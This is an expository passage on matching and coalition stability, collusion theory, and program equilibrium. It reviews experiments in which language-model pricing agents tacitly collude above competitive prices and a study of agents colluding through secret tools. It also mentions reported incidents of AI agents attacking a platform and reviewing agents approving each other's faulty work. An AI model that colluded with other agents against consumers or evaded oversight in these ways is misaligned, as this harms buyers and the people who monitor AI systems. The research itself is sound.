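In their 1996 article, Sasaki and Toda asked whether agents could be less pessimistic. They gave each agent a fixed list of the matchings it considers possible with each partner, and let a pair leave only if both members would gain under every matching on their lists. They proved that in markets where everyone must have a partner, if any agent's list leaves out even one possible matching, some preferences allow no stable matching. Guaranteeing a stable matching for all preferences therefore requires each agent to consider every possible matching, so it will turn down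 partnerships that would hurt it only if the other agents acted against their own interests.

### Forecasts based on what the others want

Sasaki and Toda fixed the lists without regard to the agents' preferences. Later work derived the forecasts from those preferences. In Li's 1993 concept of rational expectations, a pair that leaves expects the remaining agents to settle into a stable matching. The definition starts with the smallest markets, where stability is easy to check, and builds up to larger ones. Under this definition, A1 and B2 would expect A2 and B1 to pair up, so they would stay where they are.

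In some markets, rational expectations leave no stable matching. This happens with the three price-setting shops from the previous section if no more than two of them can collude. Each shop earns 0.444 if nobody colludes. If two collude, each of them earns 0.459 and the outsider earns 0.484. Suppose A and B collude. If A leaves, B and C gain by colluding with each other, so A expects to earn 0.484 and leaves. The same holds for every member of every pair. Having no pairs is also unstable, since any two shops gain by colluding. If A expected the others not to react, it would expect to earn 0.444 by leaving and would stay, so any of the three pairs would be stable.

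Hafalir (2008) proposed a weaker version called sophisticated expectations, under which every matching that is stable under rational expectations remains stable and others may be stable too. Bando and colleagues report that this version avoids Sasaki and Toda's negative result because agents' preferences limit what they can expect.

Nicolò, Salmaso and Saulle (2026), in *Rationalizable Behavior in Matching with Externalities*, object that rational expectations give a departing agent too much power, because the others must assume that it will stay alone. When A leaves in the shop example, B and C collude only because they are sure that A won't return. If B thought that A might return to collude with C, B would rather wait and be the outsider.

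Their own method starts with every possible arrangement of the other agents. It removes any arrangement in which some agent or pair would do better by acting differently, whatever it expected the rest to do. Having fewer arrangements to expect may rule out further choices, so the method repeats this step until it can remove nothing more. Two agents leave their current partners for each other only if both would gain under every arrangement that remains.

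They illustrate the procedure with an employer who has one job and three brothers who could take it. The employer likes the eldest best, then the middle brother, and would rather leave the job empty than hire the youngest. The eldest would most like none of them to be hired, and otherwise wants the job himself. The middle brother wants the job, but would rather the youngest had it. If nobody expects others to react, this market has no stable matching. For example, the eldest would quit the job if he had it, hoping it would stay empty.

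The employer will not hire the youngest, so the eldest can eliminate that outcome from his forecast. The middle brother can work this out too, and then has no reason to refuse the job. The eldest must therefore expect the middle brother to replace him if he leaves. He likes that less than keeping the job, so he stays.

Nicolò and colleagues prove that every two-sided market with one partner per agent has a matching that is stable in this sense, and that in at least one such matching, no agent can be made better off without hurting another. They assume that all agents know one another's preferences, reason soundly, expect the others to do the same, and are right about the current matching. Pricing programs bought from different vendors may meet none of these conditions. The theorem does not cover three shops of which any two can collude, but the same reasoning applies. Shop A does not leave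 its partner because it cannot rule out that B and C will each wait for another shop to collude, so each of the three possible pairs is stable.

Even when every preference is known, the choice of forecast can completely change the prediction. In another of their examples, two hospitals have one job each, and three doctors, two of them a couple, are looking for work. If the doctors expect no reaction, the only stable matching gives the first partner a job at hospital 1 and leaves the second without work. With eliminated forecasts, the only stable matching gives the second partner a job at hospital 2 and leaves the first without work. The first partner is willing to quit hospital 1 because the third doctor will then move there, which frees the job the couple prefers.

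### Conditions for stability without a reaction

Pycia and Yenmez (2022), in *Matching with Externalities*, keep the assumption that nobody reacts and ask which markets have stable matchings all the same. Agents in their model may sign several contracts, and their choices may depend on the contracts that others on the same side have signed. Stable matchings exist if the agents' choices satisfy a condition called substitutability, which has two parts:

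- An agent that rejects a contract still rejects it when it has more contracts to choose from.
- An agent rejects at least as many contracts when the others on its side are doing better.

Couples who pool their income can satisfy the second part, because when the main earner gets a raise, the other partner can be choosier about jobs. Pycia and Yenmez note that the second part may fail when production has economies of scale, because a firm whose competitors get better deals and grow may have to accept more contracts to keep up.

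They also prove that the condition is hard to relax. For any agent whose choices depend on the contracts of others on its side, even one that satisfies the first part of the condition, there are choices for the other agents that satisfy the whole condition among themselves but leave the market without a stable matching once this agent joins. In their example, a firm will hire anyone, one worker wants to work only if a second worker does, and the second wants to work only if the first does not. When both work, the second quits, and then the first does too. When neither works, the second returns, and the first follows. A stable matching would exist if every worker wanted company or if every worker wanted to be the only one, so testing each kind separately would not reveal the instability that arises when they are combined.

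### Networks of pairs

Agents often have several partners at once. Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky developed the standard stability test for this case in 1996. They treat each partnership as a link in a network, and each agent's payoff may depend on the whole network. A network is pairwise stable if it passes two checks:

- No agent would gain by cutting one of its links.
- No two unlinked agents could add a link that benefits one of them and does not hurt the other.

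Suppose a link brings each agent 4 and costs each 3, and an agent gets another 2 for each agent it can reach through one intermediary. If only A and B are linked, they earn 1 each. When B also links to C, B earns 2 and A and C earn 3 each. A and C have no reason to link directly, since each would then earn only 2. The network is pairwise stable, and the link between A and B is now worth 3 to A, up from 1 before C joined, even though A has no link to C.

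The test changes one link at a time and assumes the rest of the network stays the same. *Matching Games with Additive Externalities* (Brânzei, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how this can miss instability. To put numbers on it, suppose each of two shops gains 1 from a deal with a supplier and loses 5 if its rival has one, while the supplier doesn't care either way.

| | Shop 2 has a deal | Shop 2 has no deal |
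|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 has a deal | −4, −4 | 1, −5 |
| Shop 1 has no deal | −5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The network with both deals is pairwise stable, because a shop that cancelled its deal would lower its payoff from −4 to −5. Brânzei and colleagues use a stricter test that lets several agents change their links together, so both shops would cancel and earn 0. But with no deals left, either shop gains by signing again, and its rival then does the same, so no network passes this test.

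Each shop's payoff here is the sum of one amount for its own deal and another for its rival's. Brânzei and colleagues prove that, even with payoffs this simple, deciding whether such a game has any stable set of links is NP-hard when agents expect no reaction.

### Bargaining one deal at a time

A network shows who deals with whom, but economists who study real industries also need the terms of the deals. Many use a shortcut called Nash-in-Nash bargaining, for example to model how hospitals and insurers negotiate prices. It takes the list of deals as given and solves for the terms of each one while holding the others fixed. Each pair follows John Nash's bargaining solution. If the two parties have equal bargaining power and can pay each other, each gets what it would have without the deal plus half of what the deal adds. Together the deals form a Nash equilibrium, since no pair would change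 its terms given everyone else's.

Suppose a supplier sells to shops A and B. Before paying the supplier, each shop earns 6 if both carry the product, and a shop that carries it alone earns 10. With B's deal held fixed, the deal between A and the supplier adds 6, so A pays a fee of 3. B pays 3 for the same reason, and the supplier earns 6 in all.

The calculation is wrong if a breakdown in one deal would reopen another. If A and the supplier failed to agree, B would be the only seller and earn 10, so the supplier could ask B for a new fee of 5. Losing A would leave the supplier with 5 instead of 3, which strengthens its position against A. Let f be the fee that each shop pays. The deal with A is worth 2f − 5 to the supplier and 6 − f to A, and these are equal when f is about 3.67. The supplier then earns 7.33, which is 22 percent more than the shortcut gives.

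Nash-in-Nash can also start from the wrong list of deals, because it doesn't work out which pairs would form. Suppose each shop earns only 4 when both carry the product. Nash-in-Nash then gives a fee of 2 per shop, so the supplier earns 4 and each shop keeps 2. But A and the supplier would both gain by dropping B and splitting 10 between them, for 5 each. The supplier could probably get more than 5 by making the shops compete for the deal.

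A third weakness of Nash-in-Nash is that it treats a firm negotiating several deals at once as if it sent a separate negotiator to each meeting and the negotiators could not talk to one another. That may fairly describe a large company with many departments. It fits less well if one AI agent handles all the negotiations, because an unexpected offer from one partner could change what the agent asks of the next.

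The shortcut is exact when payoffs are separable and each contract has its own terms, as in the three-town example with separate prices. If one deal fails, the other pairs then have no reason to change anything.

### Language models choosing their groups

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) model group formation among language models as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own group. They argue that this suits teams of language models because an agent's performance depends on its collaborators and not on how the other teams are organised.

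The main experiments used six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents had to form teams to answer questions that called for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A team's value was the average of its highest individual score in each of the three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a team of k agents. Each member's payoff was an equal share of that value.

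In each round, the agents saw the current teams and stated whether they preferred a different one, and one agent could move. A run ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues did 2,400 runs, 400 for each of six methods. Three of the methods differed in how much reasoning the prompt asked for. The plain prompt asked only for a preference, and the chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The third, Coalition-of-Thought, had the model consider the members' skills, how well those skills fit together, the team's likely performance and its coordination costs before stating a preference.

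| Prompt | Runs that ended with stable teams | Consistency of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Chain of thought | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |

Consistency is the chance that an agent gives the same answer when it repeats a comparison. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more for stability than choosing well. An agent that always prefers the same second-best team will stay in it, but one whose preferences keep changing disrupts the other agents' teams.

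Teams count as stable here if the models, when asked, name no team they would rather join, even if the teams are unstable by the payoff formula. With the skill scores given for the six agents, the formula gives each agent a payoff between 0.51 and 0.57 for working alone, no more than 0.19 in any pair, and even less in larger teams. Of the 203 ways to divide six agents into teams, only the one in which all six work alone is stable by the formula. Yet randomly assigned teams counted as stable in 28.3 percent of runs. In one run that ended stable, an agent gave up working alone to join two others, although its payoff by the formula would fall from 0.57 to about 0.04. The percentages therefore measure how often the models ended up naming no team they preferred to their own, and are little evidence of whether they found the teams with the highest payoffs.

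The results also describe three models from the first half of 2024, which much more capable ones have since replaced. Guo and colleagues expect newer models to answer more consistently and therefore form stable teams more often, but they leave testing this to future work.

The assumption that an agent cares only about its own group holds in some of the earlier examples. The roommates problem is a hedonic game that may have no stable outcome, so the assumption does not guarantee one. The assumption also holds in the market where the cheapest producer serves everyone, as long as no firm enters or leaves. It fails for A1 and B2, who earn 3 or 1 in the same pair depending on what A2 and B1 do. It also fails for the pair in the four-firm quantity market, which earns more if the other two firms collude. Teams that answer separate questions may not affect each other's payoffs, but teams that bid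 for the same contract would.

*Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game* (Levando, 2021) models games in which each player's payoff can depend on what players in all the coalitions do. Each player chooses an action and states how it wants all the players grouped, and an outside rule settles any disagreement. An equilibrium always exists if players may randomise, but it may give only the probability of each grouping. In one example, two players form a coalition only if both ask for it. Their payoffs are the same together or apart, and in the equilibrium that Levando describes, they end up together a quarter of the time.

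Each agent's decision is much harder when its payoff also depends on how the other agents are grouped. In a hedonic game, where only an agent's own team matters, one of six agents has 32 payoffs to compare, one for each team it could belong to, including a team of one. If the other teams matter as well, it may have a different payoff in each of the 203 possible groupings, and it has to forecast which grouping its own move would lead to. The Coalition-of-Thought prompt has no step in which a model considers how the remaining agents would regroup.

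## How other systems hold a pair's bargain together or break it

Two shops that cannot rely on each other to keep prices high in a single round may be able to do so if they will compete again, because a shop that cuts its price now can lose profit later.

### How repetition sustains a bargain

Suppose each shop charges the high price until the other cuts, and then charges the low price forever. With the payoffs from the first price table for shops A and B, keeping the bargain pays 4 in every period, whereas cheating pays 5 once and 1 in every later period. The comparison depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a player values the next period against the present one. A payoff of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. The bargain holds if

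4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ 0.25.

A bargain to keep prices high is harder to sustain with more sellers. When n shops sell an identical good and share the monopoly profit M equally, each earns M/n per period. A shop that slightly undercuts the others wins every customer and earns M once, after which the price falls to cost and nobody profits. Keeping the bargain is worth (M/n)/(1 − δ) to each shop, where δ is the discount factor. The bargain holds if this is at least M, which requires δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

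| Sellers | Lowest discount factor that sustains the monopoly price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 |

With a discount factor of 0.6, A and B can keep the monopoly price while they are the only sellers. When C opens, they need its cooperation because buyers go to the cheapest seller, but a discount factor of 0.6 is too low to sustain the monopoly price among three. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that laboratory experiments confirm the prediction that collusion is harder with more competitors.

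Pricing programs may easily have a high enough discount factor, δ, to sustain collusion. If a program changes its price daily and its owner discounts future profit at 5 percent a year, δ is about 0.9999, and the formula would allow a cartel of more than 7,000 sellers. A cartel that large would have other problems, such as detecting who cheated. Even with two sellers, the minimum δ rises from 0.50 to 0.71 if a cheater can take the whole market for two periods before its rival reacts. A high enough δ also doesn't guarantee collusion, because charging the low price forever is an equilibrium too.

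### An outsider's price can be part of the punishment

An outsider can strengthen a pair's bargain without joining it. In the earlier market with three price-setting shops and similar goods, A and B each earn 0.459 when they collude and 0.444 when everyone competes. If A cheats, it can earn at most 0.469 for one period. The pair can keep its bargain if δ is at least 0.39.

Some of the cheater's loss comes from C cutting its price, which is 0.696 while A and B collude and 0.667 once they stop. If C charged 0.667 throughout, A and B would need a discount factor of at least 0.51 to sustain their best joint price. A tester who held C's price fixed at 0.667 would therefore wrongly conclude that a pair with a discount factor of 0.45 could not sustain it. Bringing C into the cartel raises the threshold to 0.53, so some shops are patient enough for two of them to collude but not all three. These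 thresholds apply to the prices that maximise the colluders' joint profit, and less patient shops could still sustain a smaller increase.

### Common partners as enforcers

*Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) studies people who exchange favours but interact too rarely for any two of them to sustain the exchange alone. The same arithmetic applies to software agents that lend each other computing time, or reviewing agents that approve each other's faulty work. Suppose a favour adds 10 to the payoff of the agent that receives it and subtracts 6 from the payoff of the agent that does it. Each partner needs a favour with probability 0.1 per period, and the discount factor is 0.9.

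On average, an agent gains 1 per period from the favours it receives and loses 0.6 from those it does, a net gain of 0.4. From the next period on, these net gains are worth 0.9 × 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 3.6. An agent that does a favour today loses 6 to preserve future gains worth 3.6, so it refuses. A and B alone will never exchange favours, although both would gain over time if they did.

Now suppose A and B each have the same kind of relationship with C. If refusing B would also end A's relationship with C, A would lose 7.2 by refusing, so it does the favour. In a test of A and B alone, the two would not exchange favours, but they would start once C was deployed.

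C has its own reason to drop A. Once A and B have stopped cooperating, C is A's only partner, and that relationship is worth only 3.6 to A. A would therefore refuse C's next request, so C gains nothing by continuing to help A. This makes C's threat to drop A credible, provided C finds out that A refused B.

Jackson and colleagues call a link "supported" if its two members have a partner in common. They show that every link must be supported if the threats are to work locally and survive renegotiation. When all agents are alike, the robust networks are "social quilts", which are fully linked groups joined in a tree-like pattern. Suppose A, B and C form one triangle and C, D and E form another. If A refuses B, the first triangle collapses, but C, D and E still have two partners each and carry on.

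In a ring of five, every agent also has two partners, but neighbours have none in common. One refusal leaves two agents with a single partner each. They stop doing favours, which leaves their other neighbours with one partner each, and so on until favours stop around the whole ring. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (2023), which bases a laboratory experiment on this theory, notes that a ring of more than three is not a social quilt.

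### Enforcement among strangers

Agents can punish cheating even if they don't recognise one another. Michihiro Kandori showed this in 1992 for a group whose members are randomly paired each period to play a prisoners' dilemma and see only their own games. Each member cooperates until a partner cheats, then cheats every later partner. The cheating spreads through the group and eventually reaches whoever started it.

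Punishment takes longer to arrive than in a fixed pair, so players have to be more patient. With the payoffs of the two shops, the thresholds are:

| A's partners | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|
| Always B | 0.25 |
| One of three strangers, at random | 0.44 |
| One of five strangers, at random | 0.53 |

Contagious punishment can also fail because players are too patient. In the group of six, suppose B has a discount factor of 0.95 and a partner has just cheated it. B earns more by cooperating for another round than by cheating at once, because cheating would speed up the collapse of a group from which B still profits, so the threat that B will punish by cheating is not credible. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) shows that contagious punishment can still support cooperation without excessive patience and despite a little noise. One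 remedy is a public random signal that everyone uses to decide when to stop punishing.

A few uncooperative players harm cooperation more than noise does. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) add players who always take the same action, and find that cooperation among anonymous strangers becomes impossible. The result requires a smoothness condition on the number of such players, roughly that one more or one fewer is about as likely. An earlier version, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), specifies that the result concerns large groups, which may avoid the problem by splitting into smaller ones and giving up some gains from trade.

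Even when identities are visible, cooperation fails if (1 − δ)√N grows without limit, where N is the group's size. If the group becomes a hundred times larger, 1 − δ must become ten times smaller to keep that product from growing. In a large anonymous market, a few simple programs that always undercut could therefore prevent other programs from cooperating with one another.

People cooperate more than the most pessimistic theory suggests, at least in small laboratory groups. Camera and Casari found that anonymous subjects could sustain cooperation, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing others increased cooperation significantly.

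### Contact in several markets

When the same two firms meet in several markets, a firm that cheats in one can expect punishment in all of them. Sharing more markets does not by itself help sustain collusion, because a firm can also cheat in all of them at once. If A and B share two identical markets, both the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment double, so the threshold stays at 0.50. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) identifies when sharing markets does make a difference, such as when a pair has more patience than it needs in one market and less than it needs in another.

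Suppose A and B have one market to themselves and share a second with C. Each market has a monopoly profit of 1 per period, and δ is 0.62, which is enough to keep prices high with the two sellers in the first market but not with three equal sellers in the second. C sells only in the second market and will keep its price high if its share of the profit is at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. A and B can give C 0.38 and take 0.31 each.

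A earns 0.81 per period from the two markets, including its half of the first, which is worth 0.81/0.38 = 2.13 in total. If A cheated in both markets at once, it would earn 2 and then nothing, so A and B keep to the monopoly price in both. C, which gets more than a third of the profit in the second market, also keeps to the monopoly price there. A tester who ran the same three programs in the second market alone would find that they could not sustain the monopoly price.

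*Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* estimates that airlines that meet on few routes do not cooperate on fares, while those that meet on many coordinate almost perfectly. Additional contact increases cooperation only between airlines that previously had little or moderate contact. These estimates depend on a model of the fares airlines would set if they competed, because those fares can't be observed directly. Linking markets can also hurt cooperation, because a random change in demand that looks like cheating in one market may start a price war in all of them.

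Firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) models firms that do this because entering a rival's market would bring the rival into their own. A monitor that compares prices only where both firms sell would have no prices to compare.

### Outside partners and the temptation to cheat

So far, we have assumed that a cheater cannot switch partners. Suppose instead that A can cheat B, then leave and earn w per period with C. By cheating, A gets 5 once and w in every later period, so it keeps its bargain with B only if δ ≥ 1/(5 − w).

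| What A can earn with C | Lowest discount factor that keeps A honest with B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 |

C can break up the pair if it is as good a partner as B and immediately available. A then loses nothing by cheating B and leaving, so no discount factor below 1 is enough to keep A cooperating. A delay restores much of the deterrent. If A must earn 1 for one period before earning 4 with C, the threshold falls back to 0.33.

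Lucier, Rogers and Immorlica (2013), in *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks*, study a large population where agents choose and replace their partners, and where community enforcement and contagion have no effect. Some cooperation survives because a cooperative agent gradually builds a large network of partners and would lose a lot by having to start again.

### Alliances against a third player

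In a contest with one prize, two players often gain by combining against a third, but each may gain still more by letting its ally down. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this an alliance dilemma. One of their examples is a game called Matching, in which each of three players picks one of two options. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get half each. If all three choose alike, each gets a third. Suppose C always picks the same option. A and B then face this game:

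| | B: differs from C | B: copies C |
|---|---|---|
| A: differs from C | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| A: copies C | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

System C never changes its choice. Systems A and B do best if both choose differently from C, but if only one of them does, that one gets nothing. Copying C is safer, so C's fixed choice creates a dilemma between A and B.

Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games of a similar form, with two actions per player. In each game, they fixed one player's probability of choosing each action at eleven different values in turn and checked whether the other two players faced a dilemma. In 54 percent of the games, at least one of these values produced a dilemma. Simple learning programs that adjusted their choices towards higher payoffs did badly in Matching, where they ended up copying C unless they started at the best outcome for the alliance.

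The main experiment used a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, and on every turn a player must give a chip to someone else or throw one away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins 1, and tied winners share it. Two players that swapped chips would each get a half, but either could accept a chip and give nothing back. The players were neural networks that each learned by trial and error from its own payoffs. They soon threw away all their chips and got a third each. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one of the three with a program that copied another player's moves, the copied player began giving it chips, and those two shared the prize.

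Hughes and colleagues then added contracts. At each step, a player could name a partner and propose an action for itself and one for the partner. If two proposals matched, the game forced both players to comply. Two learners with access to contracts consistently shut out a third that had no access. When all three had access, they competed to be in the winning pair.

In a further version, players could break a contract but lost 1 if they had not kept their promise within six steps. Early in training they acted almost at random and broke many contracts, which would have taught them never to sign one. To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues made them propose a randomly chosen contract at least half the time during training. Two-player alliances formed, though players gave less than under binding contracts. The learners therefore used enforcement the designers had supplied and did not develop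 any themselves.

That was a small game with small networks. Later studies use language models, which can discuss or describe an alliance in words. The team-formation runs by Guo and colleagues are one example, but their agents could not cheat a teammate after joining. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) lets four competing language-model agents choose whether to collude through secret tools, in versions of the games Liar's Bar and Cleanup. The study tests for collusion by measuring harm in the players' actual payoffs, not by checking for a Nash equilibrium, because such agents need not play one.

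Some AI systems may keep a bargain without enforcement. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports on the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, apparently against their individual interest. Agents that share a goal have no reason to cheat each other, so the thresholds in this section, which assume that each system pursues its own payoff, do not apply to them.

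### Programs that read each other's code

Programs can also make commitments without a contract or a second meeting if they can read each other's code before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program, every program receives the code of the others, and no player could do better by submitting a different program. The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. If shops A and B both submit it, both charge the high price in a single round. A shop that submitted anything else would face the other shop's low price and earn at most 1.

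Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that cooperation between CliqueBots is fragile, because two slightly different versions defect against each other. Additional players make it more fragile. If A, B and C each submit a CliqueBot that cooperates only when all three programs are identical, an update to C's program ends the cooperation between A and B.

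DupocBot, another program of this kind, cooperates only if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues recall an earlier theorem showing that two copies will both find the proof and cooperate if they search far enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The opponent's code can differ from DupocBot's as long as the proof exists. Cooper and colleagues note that any such proof may be difficult or impossible to find for a large neural network.

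A language model can read a program's code and predict whether it will cooperate, without proving it, though the prediction may be wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoners' dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled. Much stronger models have since appeared, but the task was easier than the one a program in a real market would face, because the partner's behaviour did not depend on reading the strategy's code.

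Programs may know something about each other without seeing each other's code, for example that they run on the same base model. Duclaux and colleagues represent this partial knowledge as a belief about which program the opponent submitted. In their prisoners' dilemma experiments, where cooperation stands for collusion, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs spread. They conclude that controlling what agents can learn about one another matters for safety methods in which one AI system checks another. Their formal model covers only two players, so it cannot show whether a pair's transparency to a third system would help or hurt the pair's bargain.

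### Program equilibrium with three or more players

Running the other program is often easier than proving something about it. εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the chain ends.

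With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new simulations. If ε is 0.1, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, so there are about 357 on average at the tenth level, and the process may never stop. With one opponent to simulate, the average is 0.9, so the process eventually stops.

A program could save computation by simulating only one randomly chosen other player, but it may then punish the wrong player. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, A and B each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each one that cooperates gives 3 to all three players, while each one that cheats gets 8 for itself. C can take 3 from either A or B and give it to the other. If A and B both cooperate and C takes nothing, everyone earns 6. The table shows what A earns if it cheats.

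| | B keeps cooperating | B stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| C does nothing | 11 | 8 |
| C punishes A | 8 | 5 |
| C punishes B by mistake | 14 | 11 |

B and C must both punish A to deter it, since A would still earn 8 if only one of them did. C also has to punish the right player, but if it simulates only B and sees B cheat, it cannot tell whether B cheated first or was responding to A. The bargain between A and B therefore depends on C, even though the payoffs are separable.

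Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place, and simulates all the players in those earlier rounds. The simulations always end, and every program can identify who cheated first. The shared sequence lets the programs sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could hold it to.

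Programs that work by simulation can still sustain cooperation in this example without shared random numbers, because the payoffs are separable. In general, though, they cannot reach every outcome that programs comparing code can, and Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulating programs can reach.

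## What pricing experiments show when the mix of systems changes

In a simulated market, experimenters can replace one seller and keep everything else the same. Most of the experiments described here use versions of a single market, so their results can be compared.

### The test market and the collusion index

The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues introduced this market to research on pricing algorithms in 2020. Each seller offers one product, which costs 1 to make and is similar but not identical to the others. All sellers set their prices at the same time in every period. The share of customers who buy from seller i is

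exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ [1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)], summed over all sellers j, including i.

The 1 in the formula represents customers who buy nothing. A seller that lowers its price attracts some of them, but it mostly takes customers from its rivals. The sellers' programs aren't given the formula and have to learn from their own sales and profits.

For each number of sellers, the formula gives two benchmarks, which are the single-period Nash equilibrium and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Profits in the table are per seller.

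| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Nash profit | Monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.223 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.120 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.082 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.062 | 0.169 |

The collusion index measures where the sellers' average profit lies between these benchmarks:

collusion index = (average profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

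The profit index is 0 when the sellers earn the Nash profit and 1 when they earn as much as a perfect cartel. A negative index can mean either that prices are below the Nash level or that they are so high that most customers stay away, so the index has to be read alongside the prices. For example, four sellers that all charge 3.00, far above the cartel price, earn 0.034 each, which gives an index of −0.40.

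Sellers charging the monopoly price have a strong incentive to undercut each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* calculates that one of four sellers can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50, which lowers each rival's profit to 0.08.

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning program, which keeps a table estimating the present and future profit from each price it could charge next, given last period's prices. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random to explore. It then moves the estimate for the chosen price part of the way towards the profit it just made plus the discount factor times the highest estimate given the prices just charged.

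Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, report that when all sellers used Q-learning, prices could end up above the Nash level without anyone programming the sellers to collude. Calvano and colleagues still found this when they changed the number of sellers, according to Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Other researchers dispute how general the result is. Bichler and colleagues cite work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude, and they see little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices.

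### Two copies of one language model

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran the market with two sellers that both used OpenAI's GPT-4. In each period, each seller received an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of up to 100 past periods, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous period. The instruction did not suggest collusion, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices.

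The instruction had two versions, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. The first stressed profit and warned against actions that would undermine it, while the second said that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the Nash level with both versions, but they were higher with the first, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

To test whether a seller's notes affected its prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model set the price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about as much, so the notes did affect prices, but only slightly.

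The GPT-4 result also holds for a newer model. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first instruction, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit corresponded to a collusion index of 0.43.

In another experiment, the two GPT-4 sellers received different instructions. Both still charged more than the Nash price. The seller with the first instruction charged more than its rival and earned less. It also charged less than when both sellers had that instruction. Changing a few words in the rival's instruction, which the seller never saw, therefore changed the seller's price.

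### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues increased the number of sellers from two to five, with ten runs for each number. All sellers ran the same model, a downloadable 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with instructions to use a discount factor of 0.95. Each run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 percent of the lowest one for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods at the latest.

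| Sellers | Average price | Compared with 1.47 | Compared with the Nash price for that number | Periods until prices converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | +22% | +22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | +36% | +46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | +11% | +23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | +3% | +15% | Never |

Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. But the Nash price falls as the number of sellers rises, so their percentages understate how far the larger groups stayed above the competitive level. Five sellers priced at least 15 percent above the Nash price for five sellers, rather than the 3 percent that the two-seller comparison gives. The 15 percent is a minimum because prices never converged with five sellers, and the 1.51 used to calculate it is the average of the lowest price in each run's final period.

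Adding a third seller strengthened collusion. Three sellers charged 2.00 on average, exactly the monopoly price for three. If every seller charged the average price in its market, the collusion index would be 0.91 with two sellers, 1.00 with three and 0.57 with four. Testing only two sellers would have given no reason to expect the index to rise and then fall.

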